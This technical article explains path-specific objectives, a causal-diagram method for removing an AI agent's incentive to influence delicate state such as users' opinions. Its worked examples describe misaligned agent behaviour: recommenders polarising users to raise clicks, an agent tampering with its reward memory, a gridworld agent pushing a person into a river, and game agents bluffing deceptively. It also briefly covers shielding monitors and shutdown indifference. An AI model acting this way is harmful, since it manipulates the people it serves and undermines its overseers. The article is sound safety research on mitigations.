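# Path-specific objectives: AI agents that count their influence only along intended causal pathways

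## Causal diagrams and an agent's reasons to influence people

A path-specific objective scores an artificial agent's actions by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths, whereas an ordinary objective counts every effect an action has on the agent's reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed path-specific objectives in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They intended them for situations where some paths to a high reward run through things the designers would rather the agent left alone, such as a person's beliefs or the machinery that computes the reward. The proposal builds on older statistical methods for working out how much of a cause's effect travels along each path, and on an older graphical method for identifying an agent's incentives from a diagram of its situation.

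The standard example, used throughout *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), is a system that chooses posts for a user's feed and earns reward for clicks. A post affects clicks directly, because people click on what already interests them. It also affects clicks by changing the user's opinions, since a user with stronger or narrower opinions may click more, or at least more predictably. The designers want posts that suit the user, not polarising posts that increase clicks by making the user easier to predict. Both kinds of click look the same in the logs, so stating precisely what the designers object to requires a way to distinguish clicks gained through changed opinions from all other clicks.

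### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable directly influences another and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. The arrows show that outside interference with a variable can change what is downstream of it but nothing upstream. Triggering the alarm by hand may prompt the call, but it does not cause a burglary.

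A first diagram of the recommender needs only three variables: the posts shown ($D$), the user's opinion ($O$) and the clicks ($U$). Arrows run from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and from posts directly to clicks.

The graph shows who influences whom but not how strongly, or even in which direction. A structural causal model adds that. It gives each variable a function that computes the variable's value from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and from one random input of its own, which stands for everything the modeller left out. Once the random inputs have values, every other value follows with no further chance involved. The recommender's functions are

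$$D = \pi(\mathcal{E}^D), \qquad O = f^O(D, \mathcal{E}^O), \qquad U = f^U(D, O, \mathcal{E}^U),$$

where $\pi$ is the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing posts, and each $\mathcal{E}$ is a random input.

Suppose political posts polarise the suggestible half of users and leave the other half moderate, while apolitical posts leave everyone moderate. A moderate user clicks four times a day on a feed of apolitical posts and three times a day on a feed of political ones. A polarised user clicks twice a day on the apolitical feed and nine times a day on the political one. The random input $\mathcal{E}^O$ determines whether a user is suggestible, and clicks have no random input of their own.

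An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Under $do(D = \text{apolitical})$, the user gets apolitical posts whatever the system's policy, and the opinion and the clicks then follow from their usual functions. The value that a variable $W$ takes under $do(X = x)$ is its potential response, written $W_x$. Suppose a suggestible user gets a political feed and clicks $U = 9$ times. If her feed had been apolitical, she would have clicked $U_{\text{apolitical}} = 4$ times.

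That drop from nine to four mixes two things together, because the intervention changed both the posts on the screen and the opinions of the person looking at them. A nested potential response pulls them apart. Leave the political posts on the screen, and give the user the opinions she would have had if the posts had been apolitical. Working this out takes two steps. First compute the opinion that the alternative posts $d$ would have produced; then force the opinion to that value, change nothing else, and compute the clicks:

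$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for one setting of all the random inputs. Both steps use the same setting, so they describe the same user on the same day. For the suggestible user the result is three clicks, which is what a moderate person gives a political feed, so six of her nine clicks depend on the posts having changed her mind. No user ever sees one feed while holding the opinions that a different feed would have left her with. The quantity has a value only because the model supplies functions that can be evaluated on inputs that never occur together.

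The construction is useful well beyond feeds. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain it in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, which affects test results. The nested response $T_{A_l}$ is the test result when the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been had the lecture gone online.

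### Adding an agent to the diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what its designers score it on, and the remaining nodes are ordinary variables. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A decision node has no function to determine its value until someone picks a policy, which turns the diagram into a structural causal model. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

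Decision analysts used influence diagrams for decades to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective. Their recommender diagram has two more variables than the small version above: the user's original opinions, before the system shows anything, and a model of those opinions, which the system uses to pick posts. The posts affect the user's influenced opinions, and the clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

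A causal diagram can help identify which variables an agent has a reason to control. An early criterion, defined by Everitt and colleagues in 2019, was the "intervention incentive", which exists on a variable whenever the agent would do better if it could set that variable at will. This was too broad, because an agent can stand to benefit from controlling a variable it has no way to influence. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it can do nothing to bring the resignation about. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, make the same distinction with the example of a Mr Jones who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gladly control the weather if he could, but his sprinkler has no effect on it.

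The instrumental control incentive requires that control be both useful and possible. In words, an agent has one over a variable when it can change its score by influencing that variable. The formal definition uses the nested potential response. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$E(U_{X_d};\, c, \pi^*) \;\neq\; E(U;\, c, \pi^*).$$

Here $E$ is an expected value, $U$ is the total utility (for the recommender, the clicks) and $c$ is whatever the agent observes before deciding. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects when it follows its policy. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if $X$ alone behaved as though the agent had chosen $d$ instead. Carey and colleagues require that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision $d$ in some situation that can actually arise.

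Everitt and colleagues picture this by supposing that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy can affect the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the copy that works through $X$ affects utility.

In the invented example, a political feed gets nine clicks from suggestible users and three from the rest, for an average of six. An apolitical feed gets four. The optimal policy therefore shows political posts, and the right-hand side is 6. If opinions instead behaved as though the feed had been apolitical, everyone would stay moderate while still seeing political posts, and the left-hand side would be 3. Because the two sides differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

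Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, presents the instrumental control incentive as an attempt to formalise the idea that an agent has an incentive to "try" to influence something. This notion of trying is thin, because it doesn't require plans or an internal picture of the user. A recommender that has learned by trial and error which feeds score best on its objective can meet the definition without representing opinions at all. Designers can therefore apply the definition before they understand how a trained system works inside. However, it covers only systems that do well enough at their objective for optimal behaviour to be a fair guide. It also excludes by-products. If an agent changes a variable and the change never feeds back into its utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, however large the change.

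### Finding the incentive from the arrows alone

Computing those expectations takes a complete model, and nobody has one for a real person's opinions. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph is often enough. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

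The dashed arrows stand for chains of any length.

To prove the first direction, suppose the graph has no such path. Either the decision cannot reach $X$, so $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent does, or $X$ cannot reach any utility node, so changing $X$ does not change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive. For the other direction, suppose the path exists. In a model where each variable along the path copies the one before it and every variable off the path is zero, the agent's choice of 0 or 1 becomes its utility, so the only optimal choice is 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under the choice 0, utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on $X$.

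A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model that fits it has that incentive. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out in every such model, but a path that is present doesn't show that a particular model has it. For example, if polarised users happened to click exactly as moderate ones do, a diagram with an arrow from opinion to clicks would still pass the test, even though the recommender would gain nothing from polarising anybody. This makes the test much better suited to showing that a design lacks an incentive than to showing that a deployed system has one.

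In the recommender's diagram, the user's original opinions and the model of those opinions both lie upstream of the decision, so the system cannot influence them, though it would benefit from doing so. The influenced opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the system has an incentive to control them. It also has an incentive to control the clicks themselves, as intended, because its job is to earn them. Everitt and colleagues suggest how the incentive on opinions might show up in practice. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions.

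Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing the graph alone cannot show which incentives are stronger, and that someone has to know the causal relationships. They think the need for causal knowledge is less serious than it seems, because many of the relationships follow from the designers' own choices. That seems right for the end of the path nearest the reward, where an engineer wrote the rule that turns clicks into points, but it is less reassuring for the part that depends on how a person thinks.

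The theorem covers one decision, but a real recommender makes many in sequence. The usual remedy is to fix the policy the agent will follow at all later steps, which leaves a single decision to analyse. *MONA* (2025) applies the test this way to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. When such an agent picks an action, it has a control incentive over every state of the world from that step onwards and over every future reward. If users' opinions are part of the state, the agent has reason to steer them.

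### Why leaving opinions out of the reward does not help

Leaving opinions out of the reward formula does not remove the incentive to influence them. The recommender's formula already has no term for what the user believes. The system is rewarded for clicks, and it has an incentive to influence opinions because they affect clicks. Deleting a variable from the formula removes, at most, the arrow that runs directly from that variable to the utility node. Any longer path remains. For example, today's posts shift a user's tastes, those tastes affect whether the user clicks tomorrow, and the click earns the reward. Rewarding time on the site or return visits instead would not change much, since a person's opinions affect those as well.

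Designers could instead include opinions in the reward and penalize bad ones. Someone would then have to specify which opinions are bad, which Farquhar and colleagues call an unenviable task. Succeeding at it would produce an agent with an incentive to give its users the "right" preferences, which the designers didn't want either. Penalizing any departure from a baseline avoids having to judge opinions, but it leaves a causal path from the user's opinions to the agent's score. The agent therefore still has a reason to control those opinions, in this case by holding them near the baseline.

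### Delicate and robust state

Opinions are an example of what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. The rest of the world is robust state, which the agent may use as a means to its goal. In their version of the recommender, users' preferences are delicate and users' loyalty to the service is robust. The reasoning is that a service should not reshape what people like, but may fairly win their return visits by serving them well. The price of the bandwidth a recommendation uses is also robust, since a designer might know exactly how to put it into a reward.

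The formal setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The state has a robust part $s$ and a delicate part $z$. Each part can influence both parts at the next step, and the reward can depend on both. Because $z$ influences the next $s$, there is still a causal path through $z$ to the reward even when the reward depends on $s$ alone.

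It can be hard to specify a reward for a state for any of five reasons. Sometimes the possible values are not ordered. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine even if a philosopher could produce it. In other cases a ranking exists but is vague. Most people would agree that some viewing habits are healthier than others, but few would trust a team of engineers to turn that into a formula. Much AI safety research addresses this vagueness directly, for instance by training a model of the reward from human judgements, while Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid having to resolve it.

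A clear reward may also be unenforceable. Suppose the delicate state is the physical implementation of the reward function, such as the computer memory that stores it. The designers can write a rule that punishes tampering with that memory, but an agent that tampers with it may delete the rule.

The two remaining reasons apply where a reward would be clear and enforceable. The first is that rewarding the state may be illegal. For example, a trading agent whose score rises when it deliberately moves the price of an asset may be committing market manipulation. The second is that a larger system may work only if each part keeps to its role. If a second agent relies on a measure of the first agent's performance, the first agent should not try to influence that measure. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with judges, whom we may ask to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

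"Hard to write a reward for" is thus a loose description of the last two cases, because the designers could write the reward but have good reason not to. In all five cases, a better reward function would not solve the problem, and the designers would be content for the agent to have no aims concerning the state.

### Cutting the path

Farquhar and colleagues propose keeping the reward as it is and removing the path through the delicate state from the agent's calculation. When the agent scores an action, it counts the effects that reach the reward through the robust state, and it assumes the delicate variables have the values they would have under some default behaviour. In the invented example, suppose the default is an apolitical feed, so that every user counts as moderate when the system compares its options. Political posts then score three and apolitical posts score four, so the system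 shows apolitical posts. It still earns its reward for clicks and still has reason to find posts that people like, but polarising its users no longer improves its score. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, contrast this with penalties on change: under a penalty the agent tries to avoid changing people's preferences, while under a path-specific objective it merely does not try to change them. Because the path is removed only from the calculation, the posts still affect users' opinions. The method therefore also needs the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

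## Computing an objective that counts only chosen causal paths

To score a feed by its clicks while holding opinions at their default, a designer has to give the decision $D$ two values at once, so that clicks respond to the posts under consideration and opinions respond to the default posts. An ordinary intervention, $do(D = d)$, cannot do this because it sends the same value $d$ along every arrow that leaves $D$. The method for splitting a decision comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which uses drug treatments and hiring disputes as examples.

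### Why holding variables constant is not enough

One of these examples is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its total effect on clotting combines a harm with a benefit. The pill's direct effect on clotting is easier to apply to other populations because, unlike the total effect, it doesn't depend on how likely the women were to become pregnant without the pill.

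Researchers can isolate a direct effect by holding the variables between cause and outcome constant, and there are two ways to do this. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. A researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare treated patients with untreated ones, which gives the "controlled" direct effect. Or the researcher could ask how each patient would respond to the drug if they took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Pearl calls this the "natural" direct effect.

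The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated, and the drug might help her only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because she takes no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect at a full dose of aspirin is not zero. A manufacturer considering removing the drug's headache side effect needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other headaches. Path-specific objectives also use the natural version. They give each user the opinions that user would have had under the default, rather than assigning every user the same opinions.

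Suppose that in a longer chain, $X$ affects $Z$, $Z$ affects $W$, and $W$ affects $Y$, with shortcuts from $X$ to $W$ and from $Z$ to $Y$. To measure only the effect along the whole chain, $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, we can't hold $Z$ or $W$ constant, because both must vary to pass the effect along. Instead, we fix some of the inputs to each function and let the variables themselves vary.

### Pearl's definition, step by step

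The calculation compares a new value $x$ with a reference value $x^*$, for one setting of the random inputs.

1. Choose the arrows to keep. Together they form a subgraph $g$, and every other arrow counts as cut.
2. Set $X = x^*$ and compute all the variables in the original model. Record the results.
3. Set $X = x$ and compute the variables again, working from causes to effects. Where an arrow is in $g$, the function at its head receives the newly computed value. Where an arrow is cut, the function receives the recorded value from step 2.
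4. Subtract the recorded outcome from the new outcome.

In symbols, step 3 replaces each function $f_i$ with

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; u\big),$$

where $pa_i(g)$ are the parents whose arrows are in $g$, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the reference values of the remaining parents, and $u$ stands for the random inputs. For the chain above, the modified model is

$$z = f_Z(x, u_Z), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*, u_W), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w, u_Y).$$

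The variable $Z$ now passes its new value to $W$ and its reference value, $z^*$, to $Y$. Pearl describes the method as "path switching, instead of variable fixing".

For example, let $z = 2x$, $w = z + 3x$ and $y = w + 5z$, and raise $x$ from 0 to 1. In the original model, $y$ rises from 0 to 15. In the modified model, $z = 2$, $w = 2 + 0 = 2$ and $y = 2 + 0 = 2$, so the long chain accounts for 2 of the 15. The same procedure gives 3 for the route $X \to W \to Y$ and 10 for $X \to Z \to Y$.

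Those three parts add up to the total only because the model is linear. For the suggestible user in the invented feed example, switching from apolitical to political posts has a total effect of $9 - 4 = +5$ clicks. The effect along the direct path alone is $3 - 4 = -1$, because a user whose opinions stayed moderate would click less on political posts. The effect along the path through opinion alone is $2 - 4 = -2$, because a polarised user finds an apolitical feed dull. These two effects sum to $-3$, which is eight clicks below the total. The other eight clicks occur only when both paths are active, so that a polarised user sees political posts.

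The way an objective leaves out the path through opinion therefore matters. A designer who subtracted the effect of the changed opinion alone from the total effect would get $5 - (-2) = 7$, and the system would keep showing political posts. An objective that keeps only the direct arrow counts $-1$, because it excludes both the effect of the changed opinion alone and any further gain from combining the new posts with the changed opinion.

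### From measuring an effect to maximizing it

A definition of an effect becomes an objective once someone searches for the action that makes the effect largest. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, did this for HIV treatment, using data on patients in Nigeria. A drug works through its chemistry, but it also works, or fails, through whether patients keep taking it, and toxic drugs are harder to keep taking. The authors looked for treatment rules that make the chemical effect as good as possible while adherence stays at the level it would have under an easy reference treatment $a'$. In the simplest case the rule $f$ maximizes

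$$E\big[\,Y(f(W),\, M(a', W),\, W)\,\big],$$

where $W$ is what the doctor knows about the patient, $M$ is adherence and $Y$ is the outcome. The treatment appears twice in this formula, as $f(W)$ where it acts chemically and as $a'$ where it affects adherence.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that acts repeatedly. Their path-specific objective for the action at time $t$ takes three ingredients besides the model: a subgraph $G'$ of the arrows to keep, a default action $\bar a$, and a policy $\pi$ that fixes what the agent will do at all later steps. With later behaviour fixed, only one decision remains open, and Pearl's definition applies to it directly. The score of a candidate action $a$ is its path-specific effect (written $SE$) on the total return $\mathcal{U}$, compared with the default action:

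$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) \;=\; SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}.$$

The symbol $\varepsilon$ again stands for one setting of the random inputs, and $\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}$ is the model with the later policy and the default action filled in.

In a world divided into robust state $S$ and delicate state $Z$, the designers have to cut the arrows that run from each action and from the robust state to the delicate state at the next step, from now until the end of the episode. If they cut only the arrows from actions, the agent could still influence the delicate state through the robust state. For instance, a recommender might gain a user's loyalty and then influence her opinions through the many extra hours she spends on the service. The arrows out of the delicate state stay in place, so opinions still affect clicks in the calculation.

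Proposition 1 of the paper shows that the definition then reduces to something much simpler:

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) \;=\; \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon) \;-\; \text{a constant}.$$

The term on the right is the ordinary return from action $a$, except that the delicate state takes the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ it would have had under the default action. The constant is the return from the default action, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect which one scores best. In the feed example, subtracting the default's return of 4 changes the scores from 3 and 4 to $-1$ and 0 and leaves their order unchanged.

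The proof is short. When $G'$ contains no arrow into the delicate state from the action or anything the action affects, each function that takes the delicate state as an input receives that state's recorded default value, and everything else responds to $a$ as usual. This is the same as calculating the return in the ordinary way with $\mathbf{Z}$ overwritten.

### Running the calculation

The proposition suggests a procedure that first simulates the world under the default action and records how the delicate state develops. It then simulates the world again under the candidate action, using the same random inputs. In this second run, it overwrites the delicate state with the recorded values at every step and adds up the run's rewards. It repeats both runs for many settings of the random inputs, averages the totals, and does the same for each candidate action.

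*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) draws this as a "twin network": two copies of the causal graph, one for the default decision and one for the real decision, with the user's preferences in the first copy feeding into the second. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes it as a change to the training environment. Its algorithm removes the unwanted arrows from the graph, fills in default behaviour for each variable that has lost a parent, and trains an agent in the modified model by any standard method. Either way, the designers need a default and a model good enough for working out what would have happened under it, and both are hard to get outside a simulation.

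Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a version for recommenders that needs no second simulation. It would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than the clicks the user actually makes. Posts that change the user's mind do not change the model, so the system gets no extra reward for showing them.

### Why no incentive over the delicate state remains

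$G'$ has no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on that state, whatever the model's functions are.

The test applies to $G'$ even though posts still influence opinions in the real world, because an incentive depends on the problem that the agent's behaviour solves. An agent that maximizes the path-specific objective in the real environment behaves exactly like one that maximizes ordinary return in the modified environment, whose graph is $G'$. This holds only if the values that the designers substitute for the delicate state do not depend on the action or on anything downstream of it. If the system updated its "default" opinions from a user's recent clicks within the same calculation, the agent could change its score by changing those clicks, which would reopen the path through opinion.

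The substituted values don't have to be accurate. Even a crude guess about how a user's opinions would develop by default removes the incentive to influence those opinions as completely as a perfect forecast does. However, a poor guess leads to worse actions, because the agent chooses them to suit opinions that users don't hold.

### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, who has studied how to design agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, gives an example in which the two objectives lead to different choices. A site offers a user five links, one after another, and she leaves at the first one she does not click. She clicks a cat link with probability 0.5 and a panda link with probability 0.4, but the first panda post she reads makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every panda link from then on.

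With five cat links, she reaches the second link only if she clicked the first, and so on, which gives an expected number of clicks of

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

If she is shown five panda links, she leaves at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise clicks all five, so the expected number of clicks is $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$. No mixture of cats and pandas does better, since any cat link shown first gives her another chance to leave before she is hooked, so a system that maximizes clicks shows only pandas.

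For the path-specific score, her opinion of pandas stays at its original value throughout the calculation. Each panda link then has a probability of 0.4, however many she has already clicked:

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

The system now shows cats, which still score 0.97 because their score never depended on her changing her mind. In practice it gives up about half the clicks it could have had. The size of the panda effect no longer matters either, because the system compares 0.5 with 0.4, the probabilities that she would click each kind of link as she is now.

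The example also shows how easily a poor model can undo the method. Everitt and colleagues warn that the click model must predict what the original user would do, without the effect of posts she has already read. Suppose an engineer estimates the click rate from logs of users who saw only panda links. On average such a user sees $1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.6$ links and clicks 2 of them, for a rate of 0.77. That figure mixes users' original behavior with their behavior after reading panda posts, and a system that relies on it goes back to showing pandas. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts that users saw individually, which would give the correct rate of 0.4.

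### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simple simulated environment where the agent has only three actions. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long route, little of the ice cream is left. A person is standing on the short route, beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

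| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a return of 10. For the path-specific agent, the experimenters used the simplest default, which assumes that the person stays put. When the person is on the path, the short way therefore scores zero at every later step, even after a push. The agent gains nothing by barging, so it takes the long way for a return of 1.

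The experimenters also computed what each agent would have earned under a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. The agents never received this corrected reward, which represents what the designers really want. In the last row of the results, the agent makes mistakes by taking a random action with probability 0.1 at each step.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Path-specific score | Return with the barging penalty |
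|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random mistakes | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The mistake-prone agent occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. At the next step it rescores its options from the current state, where the default is that the person stays in the river. The short way now scores 10, so the agent takes it, which is why its ordinary return is above 1. This behaviour also makes sense under the corrected reward. After an accidental push, the 11 points are lost whatever the agent does next, and finishing by the short way earns 10 points, compared with 1 for the long way.

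So the agent takes the person's position into account and will use an open path, but it gains nothing by opening one. Taylor's "causal indifference", a 2016 proposal for shutting down AI systems, has the same structure. The agent prepares both for being told to shut down by its operators and for not being told to, and its calculation ignores any influence it might have on which happens. *Human Control* (2023) points out that this is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the agent's first decision to the shutdown instruction.

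The experiment demonstrates the mathematics more than it tests it, since anyone can work out the best behaviour from the payoff table. The objective doesn't penalise pushing. An agent that pushed the person and then took the long way would score $0 + 1 = 1$, the same as an agent that took the long way at once. But pushing wastes a step, so any small penalty for delay makes the agent take the long way at once. If pushing had saved a little time for some unrelated reason, the agent would have pushed the person.

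### When the cut path was the useful one

Removing a path removes all influence along it, harmful or helpful. Sahbane and colleagues built two games that show the difference. In the first, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The player chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak player is retreating. Without a safeguard, a weak player learns to defend as a bluff. When the experimenters cut the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's, the player no longer gains from bluffing and learns to act honestly.

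In the second game, the player knows a hidden number and sends a report, and the opponent bets on the number. The player usually earns its reward when the opponent bets correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. Honest and false reports both influence the bet through the same arrow, from the report to the bet. Cutting that arrow removes all of the player's influence on its score, so the player learns nothing.

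Sahbane and colleagues compared this with "shielding", in which a monitor checks each candidate policy for deception and falls back on a known safe one if the check fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. This was possible because the games are small enough for the monitor to test every possible situation, which would not be feasible in a realistic environment. Shielding also needs a definition of deception precise enough to check, whereas a path-specific objective only requires the designer to specify which variable the agent should have no incentive to influence. The second game is still a warning about path-specific objectives, since a tutor whose score ignored every effect on its pupils' beliefs would have no reason to teach them anything.

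### Indifference compared with penalties on change

The more familiar way of protecting part of the world from an agent is to charge the agent for changing it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the price. Like a path-specific objective, the penalty needs an account of what would have happened otherwise, but it compares the actual state with that account, whereas a path-specific objective puts the account in the actual state's place.

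As a result, a penalized agent can have reasons to act on the state that are unrelated to its task. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. The agent no longer does this if the baseline is what would have happened had it done nothing, but that baseline creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

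*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines the sushi problem formally. With the task reward set to zero, only the extra term for side effects is left. If some policy then scores better than the default policy, the extra term gives the agent an incentive to interfere. The paper proposes a term that passes this test in environments without randomness. A path-specific objective passes trivially. It has no extra term, so every action scores zero when the task reward is zero.

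The same contrast applies to people. Suppose a friend shifts a user's interest from cats to pandas. A recommender penalized for any departure from her original tastes has a reason to steer her back to cats. Ward and colleagues raise this concern about penalties in general. A hard rule that her tastes must stay constant would have the same effect, with no limit on how much reward the recommender would give up to comply. Under a path-specific objective that takes her current tastes as the default, the recommender has no incentive to influence her tastes and shows her pandas because she now likes them.

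Someone also has to choose the size of a penalty. In the cats-and-pandas example, suppose we subtract two clicks for each user whose opinion the system changes. Pandas then score $2.0 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1.2$, which still beats 0.97 for cats, so the system goes on changing users' opinions. A penalty of four clicks stops it. But now take a different user, who clicks panda links with probability 0.6 from the start and so already prefers them to cats. With a penalty of four, pandas score $0.6 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 4 = 0.6$, and the system shows her cats instead. The path-specific objective needs no penalty to give the first user cats and the second user pandas, which score 1.38 for her against 0.97 for cats. The system still changes the second user's opinion of pandas 60 per cent of the time, but the objective neither rewards nor penalises that change.

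The two approaches can nevertheless come close together. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measure how far a recommender has shifted its users by taking the engagement that the chosen items earn under users' actual preferences and subtracting what the same items would earn under "safe" preferences, such as those that users would develop if recommendations were random. In their simulation this measure rated a recommender trained for long-term engagement 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one 40 per cent worse than one trained with a penalty. If a designer subtracts the measure from engagement with weight $\beta$, the result is

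$$(1-\beta)\,\times\,\text{engagement under actual preferences} \;+\; \beta\,\times\,\text{engagement under safe preferences}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the first term vanishes, and the second term alone is almost a path-specific objective with the safe preferences as the default. But a path still runs from the recommendations through users' preferences to the score, because the items in the second term are those that users picked while holding their actual, influenced preferences. To remove this path, the designer would also have to simulate what users with the safe preferences would have picked.

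## Choosing what the ignored variables are assumed to do

A path-specific objective leaves out the effects of an action that reach the reward through the delicate state, but computing it still requires a value for that state at every later step. For example, a recommender can't predict a user's clicks without assuming something about her tastes, so the designers have to decide what those tastes would do by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to decide. In their notation, $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the current robust and delicate states, and $\bar z$ is the value they assume for the delicate state $n$ steps later.

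### Three defaults

The option they consider most principled is to simulate a default policy $\bar\pi$ that the designers trust, and to record what happens to the delicate state:

$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t).$$

The right-hand side is the probability distribution of the delicate state after $n$ steps in which $\bar\pi$ chooses every action, starting from the current state of the world. For a recommender, $\bar\pi$ might show posts at random or chronologically. The designers need a simulator of the whole system, including how people's opinions respond to a feed that may never have run. The default goes wrong if the simulator is inaccurate or if the trusted policy has a strong influence of its own, as a chronological feed might if a few prolific accounts filled most of it.

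Designers who can't build such a simulator can write down a rule $\hat p$ for how the delicate state drifts by itself:

$$\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t).$$

They then need to know only how the state usually changes, for example that interest in a football tournament fades after it ends. Averaging over the actions of a default policy would also produce a rule of this form, so using the rule directly avoids the simulation. The evidence for such a rule is weak, because most records of changing tastes come from people who were already using a recommender. A rule fitted to those records includes the recommender's past influence as if it were natural drift.

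The simplest choice is to freeze the state at its present value:

$$\bar z = z_t.$$

Assuming that the ignored variables stay as they are now requires only measuring their present state, and it works well if they would change little anyway. Over a long period, though, an agent that ignores its influence on people's tastes ends up planning for tastes they no longer have.

Suppose a magazine has to decide today which of two newsletters to send a reader for the next ten weeks. She would open a gardening newsletter with probability 0.6 this week and a cooking newsletter with probability 0.4. Autumn is coming, and left to herself she would lose interest in gardening by 0.05 a week and gain as much interest in cooking. If the magazine went on sending its old digest, which covers both subjects, the digest would halve that drift. The expected number of newsletters she opens then depends on the default:

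| Default | Gardening | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes frozen at today's values | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Rule for how tastes drift | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Simulation of the old digest | 4.875 | 5.125 |

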